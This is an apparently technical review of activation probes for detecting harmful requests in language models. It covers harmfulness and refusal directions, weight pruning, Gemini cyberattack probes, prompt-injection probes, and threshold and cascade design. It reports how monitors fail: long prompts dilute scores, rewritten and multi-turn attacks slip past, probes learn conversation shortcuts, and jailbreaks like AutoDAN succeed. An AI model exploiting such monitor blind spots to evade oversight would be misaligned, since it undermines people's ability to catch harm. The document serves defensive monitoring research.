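Suppose a model has one feature for fraud, one for weapons and one for psychological abuse. The average activations are (4, 0, 0) for fraud prompts, (0, 4, 0) for weapons prompts, (0, 0, 4) for abuse prompts and (0, 0, 0) for safe prompts. A probe trained on fraud and weapons might use the direction from the safe average to the average of those two harms, which is (2, 2, 0). It gives fraud and weapons a score of 8 and safe prompts a score of 0, so it separates them perfectly. But it also gives abuse a score of 0, even though abuse is as readable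 in the model's activations as the other two harms.

If a fourth feature has the value 4 for every harm and 0 for safe prompts, the direction becomes (2, 2, 0, 4). Fraud and weapons then score 24 and abuse scores 16, so all three exceed a threshold of 12.

The fourth feature might not represent harm, though. If all the safe examples came from one instruction dataset, it could respond to any prompt written in a different style. The activations and the angles between the directions would be the same as for a harm feature, but a harmless question from another source would also score 16 and set off the alarm.

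A detector doesn't need a causal feature, since it can use information that doesn't affect the model's output. Causal tests still help identify what a direction represents.

### Harmfulness and refusal

In the best-known test of this kind, Zhao and colleagues sorted prompts into four groups by whether each prompt was harmful and whether the model refused it. Activations for refused harmful prompts formed one cluster, and activations for answered harmless prompts formed another. They then compared the other two groups with these clusters. Harmful prompts that the model answered lay closer to the refused harmful prompts at the end of the user's instruction, but closer to the answered harmless prompts at the end of the chat template.

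This gives one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In Llama 2 they are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding a multiple of either direction to the model's activations while it runs (steering) makes the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions represent different things.

Zhao and colleagues designed a "reply inversion" task to distinguish a sign of harm from a push toward refusing. They describe a request to the model, ask whether the request could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A sign of harm should produce "Certainly", while a push toward refusing should produce "No".

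| Request | Normal answer | After steering by harmfulness | After adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (harmfulness added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (harmfulness subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction evidently does more than trigger particular words, because adding it makes the model refuse in an ordinary conversation but say "Certainly" when asked whether a request is harmful. The refusal direction seems much shallower. Adding it makes the model answer "No" to that question even about a request involving a bomb, although "No" means that the request is harmless. A reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer, and Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction might mainly elicit refusal words.

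This is good evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate, but it doesn't show whether the direction represents harmfulness or just topic. A direction that represented "this is about something dangerous" would also change the answer about the cake to "Certainly".

The causal result may not hold for every model either, although Mishra and colleagues confirmed on 15 models that activations at the two positions carry different information. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried the reply inversion task on two newer models. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of the answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 23% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter comparison with random directions of equal strength, the harm direction reversed none of Llama's answers and pushed them toward "safe".

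Zhao and colleagues briefly report that harmfulness directions vary from one risk category to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. This is the most worrying finding for unseen hazards, because the feature that known hazards share most strongly may be refusal. A detector that relies on that feature will miss any hazard that the model does not refuse.

### Fifty-five probes on nearly one line

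Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic about shared directions in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They trained each probe on the attention-layer outputs of Llama-3.1-8B for ten harmful prompts and ten ordinary Alpaca instructions. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on test data.

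They then asked how many dimensions the 55 weight vectors span. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value σ, whose square measures how much of the vectors' combined squared length lies along it. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions, m, for which

(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

With τ set to 0.95, the effective rank was 1 in every layer but one. If the weight vectors have equal lengths, this means they typically lie within about 13° of a single line, so the probe for employment scams is almost the same as the probe for racial hate.

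That is what one would expect if the model had a single harm feature. It's also what one would expect if the probes had mostly learned to recognise Alpaca, since every probe used Alpaca for its safe examples. Several of the paper's own results make the second explanation hard to dismiss:

- Shah and colleagues combined the 55 probes into one detector, which flags a prompt if any of them does, and tested it on HarmBench requests and school mathematics problems. Its average accuracy was only 65%, with 50% expected from guessing, although the middle layers did better.
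- They grouped the probes by similarity and compared the groups with the dataset's broader harm categories. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the average was 0.0003 and the best layer reached 0.07. The small differences that remain between the probes hardly reflect the kind of harm at all.
- Some harmless words set the probes off. In a sentence about a chef sharpening knives and other "cooking weapons", the word "weapons" scored 0.92 out of 1, and "threat" in a forecast of thunderstorms scored 0.85.

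The low rank is also more a property of the probes than of the model. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%. The activations contain several directions that separate these harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts, and the original probes happened to learn nearly the same one.

On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, steering along the main direction raised the share of safe responses from 89% to as much as 100%, with a small loss of accuracy on general knowledge questions. Steering also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt until it works, from 94% to 50% on Llama. On a Qwen model, the attack succeeded every time, with or without steering. Deleting the direction made little difference to either model.

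Shah and colleagues made the model safer by subtracting a harm direction, which is odd because in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, adding harmfulness caused refusals and subtracting it made the model call a bomb request harmless. One possible explanation is that singular value decomposition doesn't determine which end of a direction is harmful, so subtracting the direction may have added harmfulness. Another is that steering during the answer acts on the harmful text the model is writing, not on its assessment of the request. Either way, the steering result shows that the direction affects behaviour in one model but doesn't establish what the direction represents.

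### Shared directions in an untrained network

A forum report by Maruyama and Pace, *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, includes a control that most of this work lacks. They tracked seven kinds of harm across 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, from its random starting weights to the finished chatbot. For each kind, they computed the direction from the model's average activation on 1,000 Alpaca prompts to its average activation on 1,000 harmful prompts.

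In the finished model, the directions for violence, financial crime, drugs and weapons, and non-violent crime were fairly close together. Hate speech and discrimination were further away, and privacy violations were the clearest outlier. The harms therefore had something in common but did not share a single direction.

But much of this arrangement was already present in the network with random weights. That network's directions also separated harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts very well, presumably because even a random network gives different activations to different words. When Maruyama and Pace reworded the test prompts with new vocabulary, AUROC in some early versions of the network fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. The random network's AUROC was near chance only on Wang and colleagues' harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites, where performance rose more steadily during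 training.

So harms can be readable, and can share a direction, in a model that has no concept of them. The finished model may still have one. The arrangement of the directions changed considerably early in pretraining, and only directions from later versions could steer the finished chatbot in a controlled way. Adding these directions made it refuse far more often, sometimes nearly always, but subtracting them lowered its refusal rate only a little. Something that influences behaviour therefore develops during training, but angles between directions are a poor way to find it.

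### Deleting weights that support harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched the model's weights, instead of its activations, for a shared part. They estimated how much each weight contributes to harmful answers, excluded weights that also matter for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. This removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

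The models then gave far fewer harmful answers, even under attacks that normally get past their refusals. When an attack combined translation into other languages with role-play, the average harmfulness of Llama's answers fell from 0.238 to 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmfulness fell less, from 0.425 to 0.239, under an attack that fills the prompt with hundreds of invented harmful exchanges. The models mostly kept their general abilities, with the largest loss in following instructions.

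Orgad and colleagues tested whether a model uses the same weights for different kinds of harm, including malware, hate speech, physical harm, adult content and privacy violations. They chose weights using examples of one kind, altered those weights, and tested the model on another kind. They removed examples that belonged to both kinds, so a request for malware that steals personal data could not influence the choice of weights for a test on privacy. Altering the weights chosen from any one kind substantially reduced harmful answers about the others. The weights for malware and physical harm also overlapped a good deal, and had almost no overlap with the weights for answering trivia questions.

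Two controls make it unlikely that the effect is just general damage to the network. Deleting random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. Deleting the weights that support factual recall damaged both harmful and factual answers, so the method can't isolate every ability.

This is much stronger evidence of sharing than the angles between probes, because the effect carried over from one harm to another and changed what the model did. It shows that the weights are necessary for harmful answers, but not that they are sufficient. Orgad and colleagues found that a model reduced to those weights alone stops working.

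The sharing also seems to depend on safety training. In models without it, harmful answers were much harder to suppress without damaging other abilities. In a series of OLMo versions, a clear separation beyond refusal first appeared when developers trained the model to prefer acceptable answers over harmful ones. All the harms in the test are ones that chatbot developers commonly train their models to refuse, so a category left out when Orgad and colleagues chose the weights could still have been part of the model's safety training. The test therefore doesn't show whether the same weights support answers about a hazard that safety training never covered, which is the question that matters for unseen hazards.

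### Producing harm and recognising it

Even if one mechanism produces every kind of harmful text, the model may recognise harmful requests in many separate ways. In a building where smoke, gas and flood sensors all set off the same siren, cutting the siren's wire silences all three alarms, but that doesn't show that one sensor detects all three hazards. If carbon monoxide leaks in and no sensor detects it, the siren won't sound.

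Orgad and colleagues' own results suggest that language models are organised a little like this. They compared four abilities: writing a harmful answer, refusing, explaining why a request is harmful, and answering yes or no when asked whether it is. Deleting the weights for harmful answers left the other three largely intact, and the weights that support each ability were mostly different. (The altered models often refused even to discuss a harmful request, so the experimenters had to supply the opening words of an answer before they could measure the other abilities.)

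A detector that screens prompts relies on a model's ability to recognise harm, and the transfer from malware to hate speech doesn't establish whether that ability generalises across hazards. A closer test would be to delete the weights a model uses to recognise malware and see whether it can still recognise privacy violations.

The privacy results hint that the two experiments might give different answers on whether harm is one concept. Privacy was the outlier among Maruyama and Pace's directions, but Orgad and colleagues also tested privacy, and the effect they found carried over between almost all pairs of harms. The experiments used different models and prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

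### Refusal, topic or tone

All of these results could hold even if the shared part is not harm. Refusal is the most obvious alternative, and it explains some of the evidence. In OLMo versions from before preference training, the effect of deleting weights largely disappeared once the experimenters disabled refusal. In the finished models, deleting weights still reduced harmful answers when refusal was disabled, and the models often wrote repetitive nonsense instead. Refusal may not be a single thing either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 refusal directions and finds that steering along different ones produces different types of refusal.

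Topic is harder to rule out as an explanation. After Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights for harmful answers, the models also refused harmless questions about financial advice more often. They attribute this to a link between the mechanism behind harmful answers and the topics that the model has learned to refuse. If so, the part shared across harms may cover a collection of sensitive topics, and would help with a new hazard only if that hazard resembled one of them. Tone and wording also remain possible explanations wherever the safe examples all come from Alpaca, as the result from the untrained network shows.

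Reblitz-Richardson reduced these problems by comparing matched requests that lead the model to opposite moral judgments. The experiment copied activations from one request into the other and measured how far the model's tendency to refuse shifted. It then copied only the part of the activations along chosen directions. If copying everything shifts refusal by 10 units and copying only the part along the harm direction shifts it by 3, the harm direction transfers 0.3 of the effect.

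On OLMo-3, copying the harm direction transferred 0.33 of the effect on refusal. Copying up to 16 directions of moral content did no better for refusal, at 0.24, but transferred 0.66 of the effect on moral judgment. With only 42 pairs, the difference between refusal and judgment is still uncertain. A single harm direction therefore has some causal influence on refusal even between matched requests, but most of what drives refusal lies outside that direction. The direction along which the matched requests differed most had almost no effect (0.03), so steering or detection methods that choose a direction because it accounts for the most variation, as Shah and colleagues' does, may choose one with little causal influence.

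The result was different in Llama-3.1, where moral content transferred 0.85 of the effect on refusal, compared with 0.59 for the harm direction alone. The representations a model uses when it refuses apparently vary between families, so finding a shared harm feature in one model doesn't guarantee that another model has one.

Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 82% of the harm direction in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, lies outside the directions that represent moral content. If a user asks how to move small things around a girlfriend's flat until she stops trusting her memory, a model could therefore represent the request as cruel while its harm direction barely activates.

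## Activation monitors built for deployed models

Companies already run activation probes on live traffic, where a harmful request may arrive inside a million-token prompt or in an email that an AI agent opens. Several teams have tested how well probes work under such conditions. None of their monitors uses contrastive training, but the results show which distribution shifts break a working monitor and how engineers respond.

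### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short, and tested them on other kinds of input. The long test prompts combined a short request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the "rewritten" set, another language model recast each attack as part of a story. The table gives error rates in per cent.

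| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
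| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because of simple arithmetic. It scores every token and takes the average:

score = (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Suppose a probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, and a harmful request has 50 tokens that score +10 each while every other token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt the average is +4.5, and the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. An attention probe learns to give more weight to the tokens that matter, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of other tokens still add up and dilute the harmful tokens' scores.

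Kramár and colleagues instead computed the weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and kept the highest, so a longer prompt can't dilute the request. Keeping the highest score can cause false alarms, though, because a longer prompt has more runs in which something harmless might score highly. If one run in ten million does so by accident, the chance of a false alarm is 0.01% for a 1,000-token prompt and about 9% for a 900,000-token prompt. Several other designs that kept a maximum had this problem, flagging between 7% and 82% of long harmless prompts.

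Training on long prompts worked slightly better than the new design, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Neither remedy greatly improved detection of the rewritten attacks. The rolling-window probe missed 42.5% of them, and the ordinary attention probe missed 43.4%. Multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually, were also hard to detect, and the training set contained only 41 of them.

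Kramár and colleagues report that these findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The findings are good evidence that a probe can detect the same hazard in very different contexts. However, all the attacks concerned cybersecurity, so the experiment did not test the probes on an unseen hazard.

### A probe for high-stakes conversations

A broader label might cover hazards that nobody listed separately. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise any conversation that could lead to significant harm, whether through a medical error, a financial loss, manipulation or an accident. This label is unusually close to a general concept of hazard, though the task differs somewhat from detecting hazardous requests because the user need not be malicious.

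GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in four languages. It first generated pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote a message for each, keeping the two messages as similar as possible. Early versions contained too many telltale words, so McKenzie and colleagues removed examples that a classifier using only word frequencies could label too easily. They trained the probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes, tool-using agents and conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers.

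The attention probe's average AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.929 for a prompted Llama-3.3-70B (another table in the paper lists 0.970 for Llama). At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The probe needs far less compute because it reuses activations that the monitored model already computes. It adds about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion.

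These scores probably overstate the probe's performance somewhat, because GPT-4o both wrote the training data and labelled the test sets, and McKenzie and colleagues dropped conversations whose stakes it rated ambiguous. But the probe far outperformed a word-frequency classifier on the outside collections, so it had learned more than vocabulary.

Two of the six collections were not used to develop the probes. On one, Aya Redteaming, the probes beat every monitor except the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. On the other, a mental-health collection, they did worse than nearly all the other monitors. McKenzie and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the probes failed to learn what "high-stakes" means there. The training data had included hundreds of examples about emotional vulnerability, so even a broad label with relevant examples doesn't guarantee that a probe will cover a topic.

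Individual words could also mislead the probe. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" and stopped flagging it when the experimenters deleted "emergency".

### Prompt injections and the conversation around them

Monitoring an AI agent introduces a different kind of surface correlate, position in the conversation. Kale and Vishwanath studied this in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (October 2026), using six open models in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. In the usual test, the positive examples are moments just after the agent reads injected instructions, and the negative examples are other moments in the same attacked conversations.

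A classifier could pass this test without reading the text or the model's activations. It used seven numbers, such as the count of messages so far and the length of the latest tool output, and reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes. The probes did detect the injection to some extent, since they could usually rank an attack above the same moment without it, but at the default threshold they also flagged most of the harmless versions.

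The remedy was the matched training data described earlier, which adds harmless text in the attack's format and the same moments without the injection. The table shows the median percentage flagged across the six models at the default threshold. No training data came from the "new" applications.

| Test case | Standard probe, familiar applications | Matched data, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched data, new applications |
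|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless text in the attack's format | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Attack in plain text | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

False alarms fell sharply, even in new applications. The matched version also used a slightly different classifier, but that classifier still flagged 95% of the harmless formatted text when trained on the standard data. Detection of plain-text attacks in new applications also fell, from 95% to 58%. Part of that loss comes from the threshold, because the matched probe was better than the standard probe at ranking these attacks above their harmless counterparts.

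The matched data had to resemble the shortcut closely. Adding harmless moments from the same positions as the attacks cut false alarms on such moments from 57% to 22%, but adding the same number from other positions cut them only to 45%. The formatting remedy, which used harmless text in one attack template, was also narrow. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless text into two other templates, the probe flagged 49% of it in familiar applications, compared with 11% in the template used for training.

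### Asking the model to classify first

In *Prompted to Discriminate* (October 2026), David and Fomin tried to improve the probe's input rather than its training examples. They tested whether appending a classification instruction to the prompt helps a probe on datasets left out of its training, as in Fomin's earlier benchmark. They ranked the malicious prompts from nine such datasets against one shared pool of benign prompts.

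The instruction raised average AUROC by 0.038 for Llama, 0.032 for Gemma and 0.006 for Qwen, which had little room to improve. The benefit was largest where the probe had been weakest, such as on HarmBench, where Llama's AUROC rose from 0.809 to 0.911. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the average share of malicious prompts caught rose from 31% to 51% for Llama, 18% to 42% for Gemma and 30% to 35% for Qwen.

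These averages include some very poor results. On Mosscap, the collection of password-extraction attempts, the probe with the instruction had an AUROC of 0.916 on Gemma but caught only 3.8% of the attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. On Qwen, it caught 0.5%.

The gain may not come from the model judging harm, since meaningless class names improved the ranking about as much as real ones. David and Fomin leave open whether a classification task makes any property of the text easier to read from the model's activations or specifically brings out what the model learned in safety training.

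In Gemma, the directions from benign to malicious prompts for different sources were nearly at right angles without the instruction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18, and almost parallel with it, at 0.90. This shared direction looks like the feature that would help with an unseen hazard, but it might partly represent how the benign pool differs from everything else, because every source used the same pool. A direction learned from the other sources also transferred much better to a new source when the appended text was an irrelevant fact about the ocean.

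### Shifts that the engineers expected

Most of these remedies began when researchers noticed a particular failure. Kramár and colleagues knew that Gemini accepts very long prompts, so they designed a probe to be unaffected by prompt length. One of their designs came from AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program to improve the program's score. Here, the score included errors on long prompts. Kale and Vishwanath knew that position and formatting revealed the label, so they added examples in which neither did. McKenzie and colleagues went further by asking for variety in topic, tone, language and type of harm, but they still had to choose which features to vary.

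A team can anticipate many shifts this way because it can look up details of its own product, such as the longest prompt the model accepts and the tools an agent uses. But a hazard that nobody has thought of doesn't appear in any specification. Making a cyberattack probe work on million-token prompts does not help it recognise the request about moving small things around a girlfriend's flat. McKenzie and colleagues similarly warn that monitoring requires choosing concepts in advance and leaves blind spots where the choice was incomplete.

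The classification instruction is the most promising exception, because it isn't tailored to one type of attack. David and Fomin found that tailoring it to a particular benchmark made it transfer worse. But they held out one dataset at a time, so when they held out HarmBench, the training data still included AdvBench, another set of direct harmful requests. In Fomin's benchmark, detection of direct requests fell much further when both were missing from training. Nobody has reported whether the instruction helps in that harder test.

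Engineers can limit the damage when a monitor fails to generalize by resetting its threshold, passing some inputs to a slower classifier, or collecting examples and retraining it.

### Resetting the threshold on live traffic

Recalibration requires only ordinary traffic, so a team can do it before seeing any examples of a new hazard. Without it, a monitor can raise far more false alarms than intended. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on tidy instruction data, a linear probe on Llama-2 flagged about 20% of harmless prompts from real users. Another detector, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model.

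The same problem affects quite different monitors. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors, which are harmful behaviours planted in a model and set off by a trigger. Its score is normally about 0.68 on news summaries and 0.83 on school mathematics, so a threshold suited to one would be wrong for the other. However, triggered inputs score far below both.

Recalibration can have mixed effects on detection. Kale and Vishwanath compared a threshold carried over from the training applications with one that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the new application:

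| Detector in new applications | Attacks stopped, old threshold | Attacks stopped, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 80% | 87% |
| Probe with matched data | 82% | 74% |
| Text classifier with matched data | 38% | 87% |

These figures cover only attacks that had succeeded against the agent. The text classifier already ranked attacks well, but the old threshold hid this. The matched probe detected somewhat fewer attacks because the new threshold was stricter. The stricter threshold also reduced the number of tool outputs needing a second check from about 37,000 to 21,000 per million.

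Changing a monitor's threshold can't correct errors in how it ranks inputs. Tehabsim and colleagues found that after recalibration, some detectors missed most attacks of a particular type despite a high AUROC. The live traffic used to set a threshold can also contain the hazard the team wants to catch. If a new hazard makes up 2% of traffic and the team sets the threshold to flag 1% of all traffic, the monitor can catch at most half of the hazard, however well it ranks inputs.

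### Passing uncertain cases to a slower classifier

A prompted language model costs too much to run on every message, but it can review those that a probe can't classify confidently. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the reduction in error.

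McKenzie and colleagues sent the messages whose probe scores were closest to the median to a second model, then averaged the two scores. When the second model was a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter classifier, sending it 40% of messages worked as well as sending it all of them. They don't recommend this rule for deployment. Half of their test messages were high-stakes, so the median fell where the probe was unsure. In ordinary traffic, it would fall among harmless messages.

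Using a general-purpose language model as a slower, second classifier could help with unseen hazards because it may recognise a harm that the probe never trained on, but it can only catch prompts that the probe sends to it. Suppose a probe flags 10% of the requests for a new hazard, sends 20% to the slower classifier and confidently lets 70% through. If the slower classifier catches nine-tenths of what it receives, the system catches 28% of the requests, and even a perfect classifier would raise that only to 30%. The two-threshold design works best for prompts that the probe scores as ambiguous, and the probe may not score prompts about an unseen hazard that way.

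As a precaution, a team can send a small random sample of the prompts that the probe passes to the slower classifier, which takes little extra compute. If 1,000 requests a day involved the unseen hazard and the probe passed 700 of them, a 1% sample would include about seven. Checking these would hardly reduce the harm directly, but it could alert the team to the hazard.

### Collecting examples of a new hazard

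A probe can improve quickly once a team has examples from the data it will monitor. McKenzie and colleagues had spare labelled data for four of their test collections, and adding 32 examples from a collection clearly improved the probe's performance on it. With more examples, the probe outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic training data remained useful even with 256 new examples, so a team wouldn't have to discard it.

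*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tested the whole cycle of detecting a new kind of harm, labelling it and repairing the system. Llama Guard 3 screened a stream of prompts and responses from WildGuardMix. Small probes used Llama Guard's activations to estimate the probability that each verdict conflicted with the operator's policy. Sandoval and Topcu kept ten harm categories out of the probes' training, then introduced them into the stream one at a time. An alarm, which required no labels, sounded if the probes flagged likely conflicts persistently more often than usual.

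The alarm sounded in all 100 runs. After each alarm, the system collected labels for fresh examples and refitted the probes. This brought the probes back to roughly their earlier standard in 79 runs within a fixed labelling budget, and in 87 when only the supply of data limited the labelling. The plan for the remaining runs was to fine-tune Llama Guard itself.

This is encouraging, since the probes had no training examples of the new category before the alarm. But by the time the alarm sounded, the new category made up a median of 11.5% of the stream, which would be 115,000 requests on a service with a million requests a day. The method detects a change in traffic, and a hazard that accounts for one request in a thousand might never change it enough to trigger the alarm. Sandoval and Topcu also acknowledge that a new problem can go unnoticed if it doesn't alter how often the probes give uncertain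 outputs. All ten categories came from WildGuardMix, whose topics overlap, so related harms probably remained in the training data.

Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of one detector's reference prompts with examples of a particular attack, and found that better coverage of one type of attack could reduce coverage of others. A team that adds psychological abuse to its training data should therefore retest its detection of fraud and weapons before releasing the update.

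This kind of repair may be harder for a contrastively trained detector. Refitting Llama Guard's probes worked in most runs because its activations still contained the information needed to draw the new boundary, and a collapsed embedding may have lost that information.
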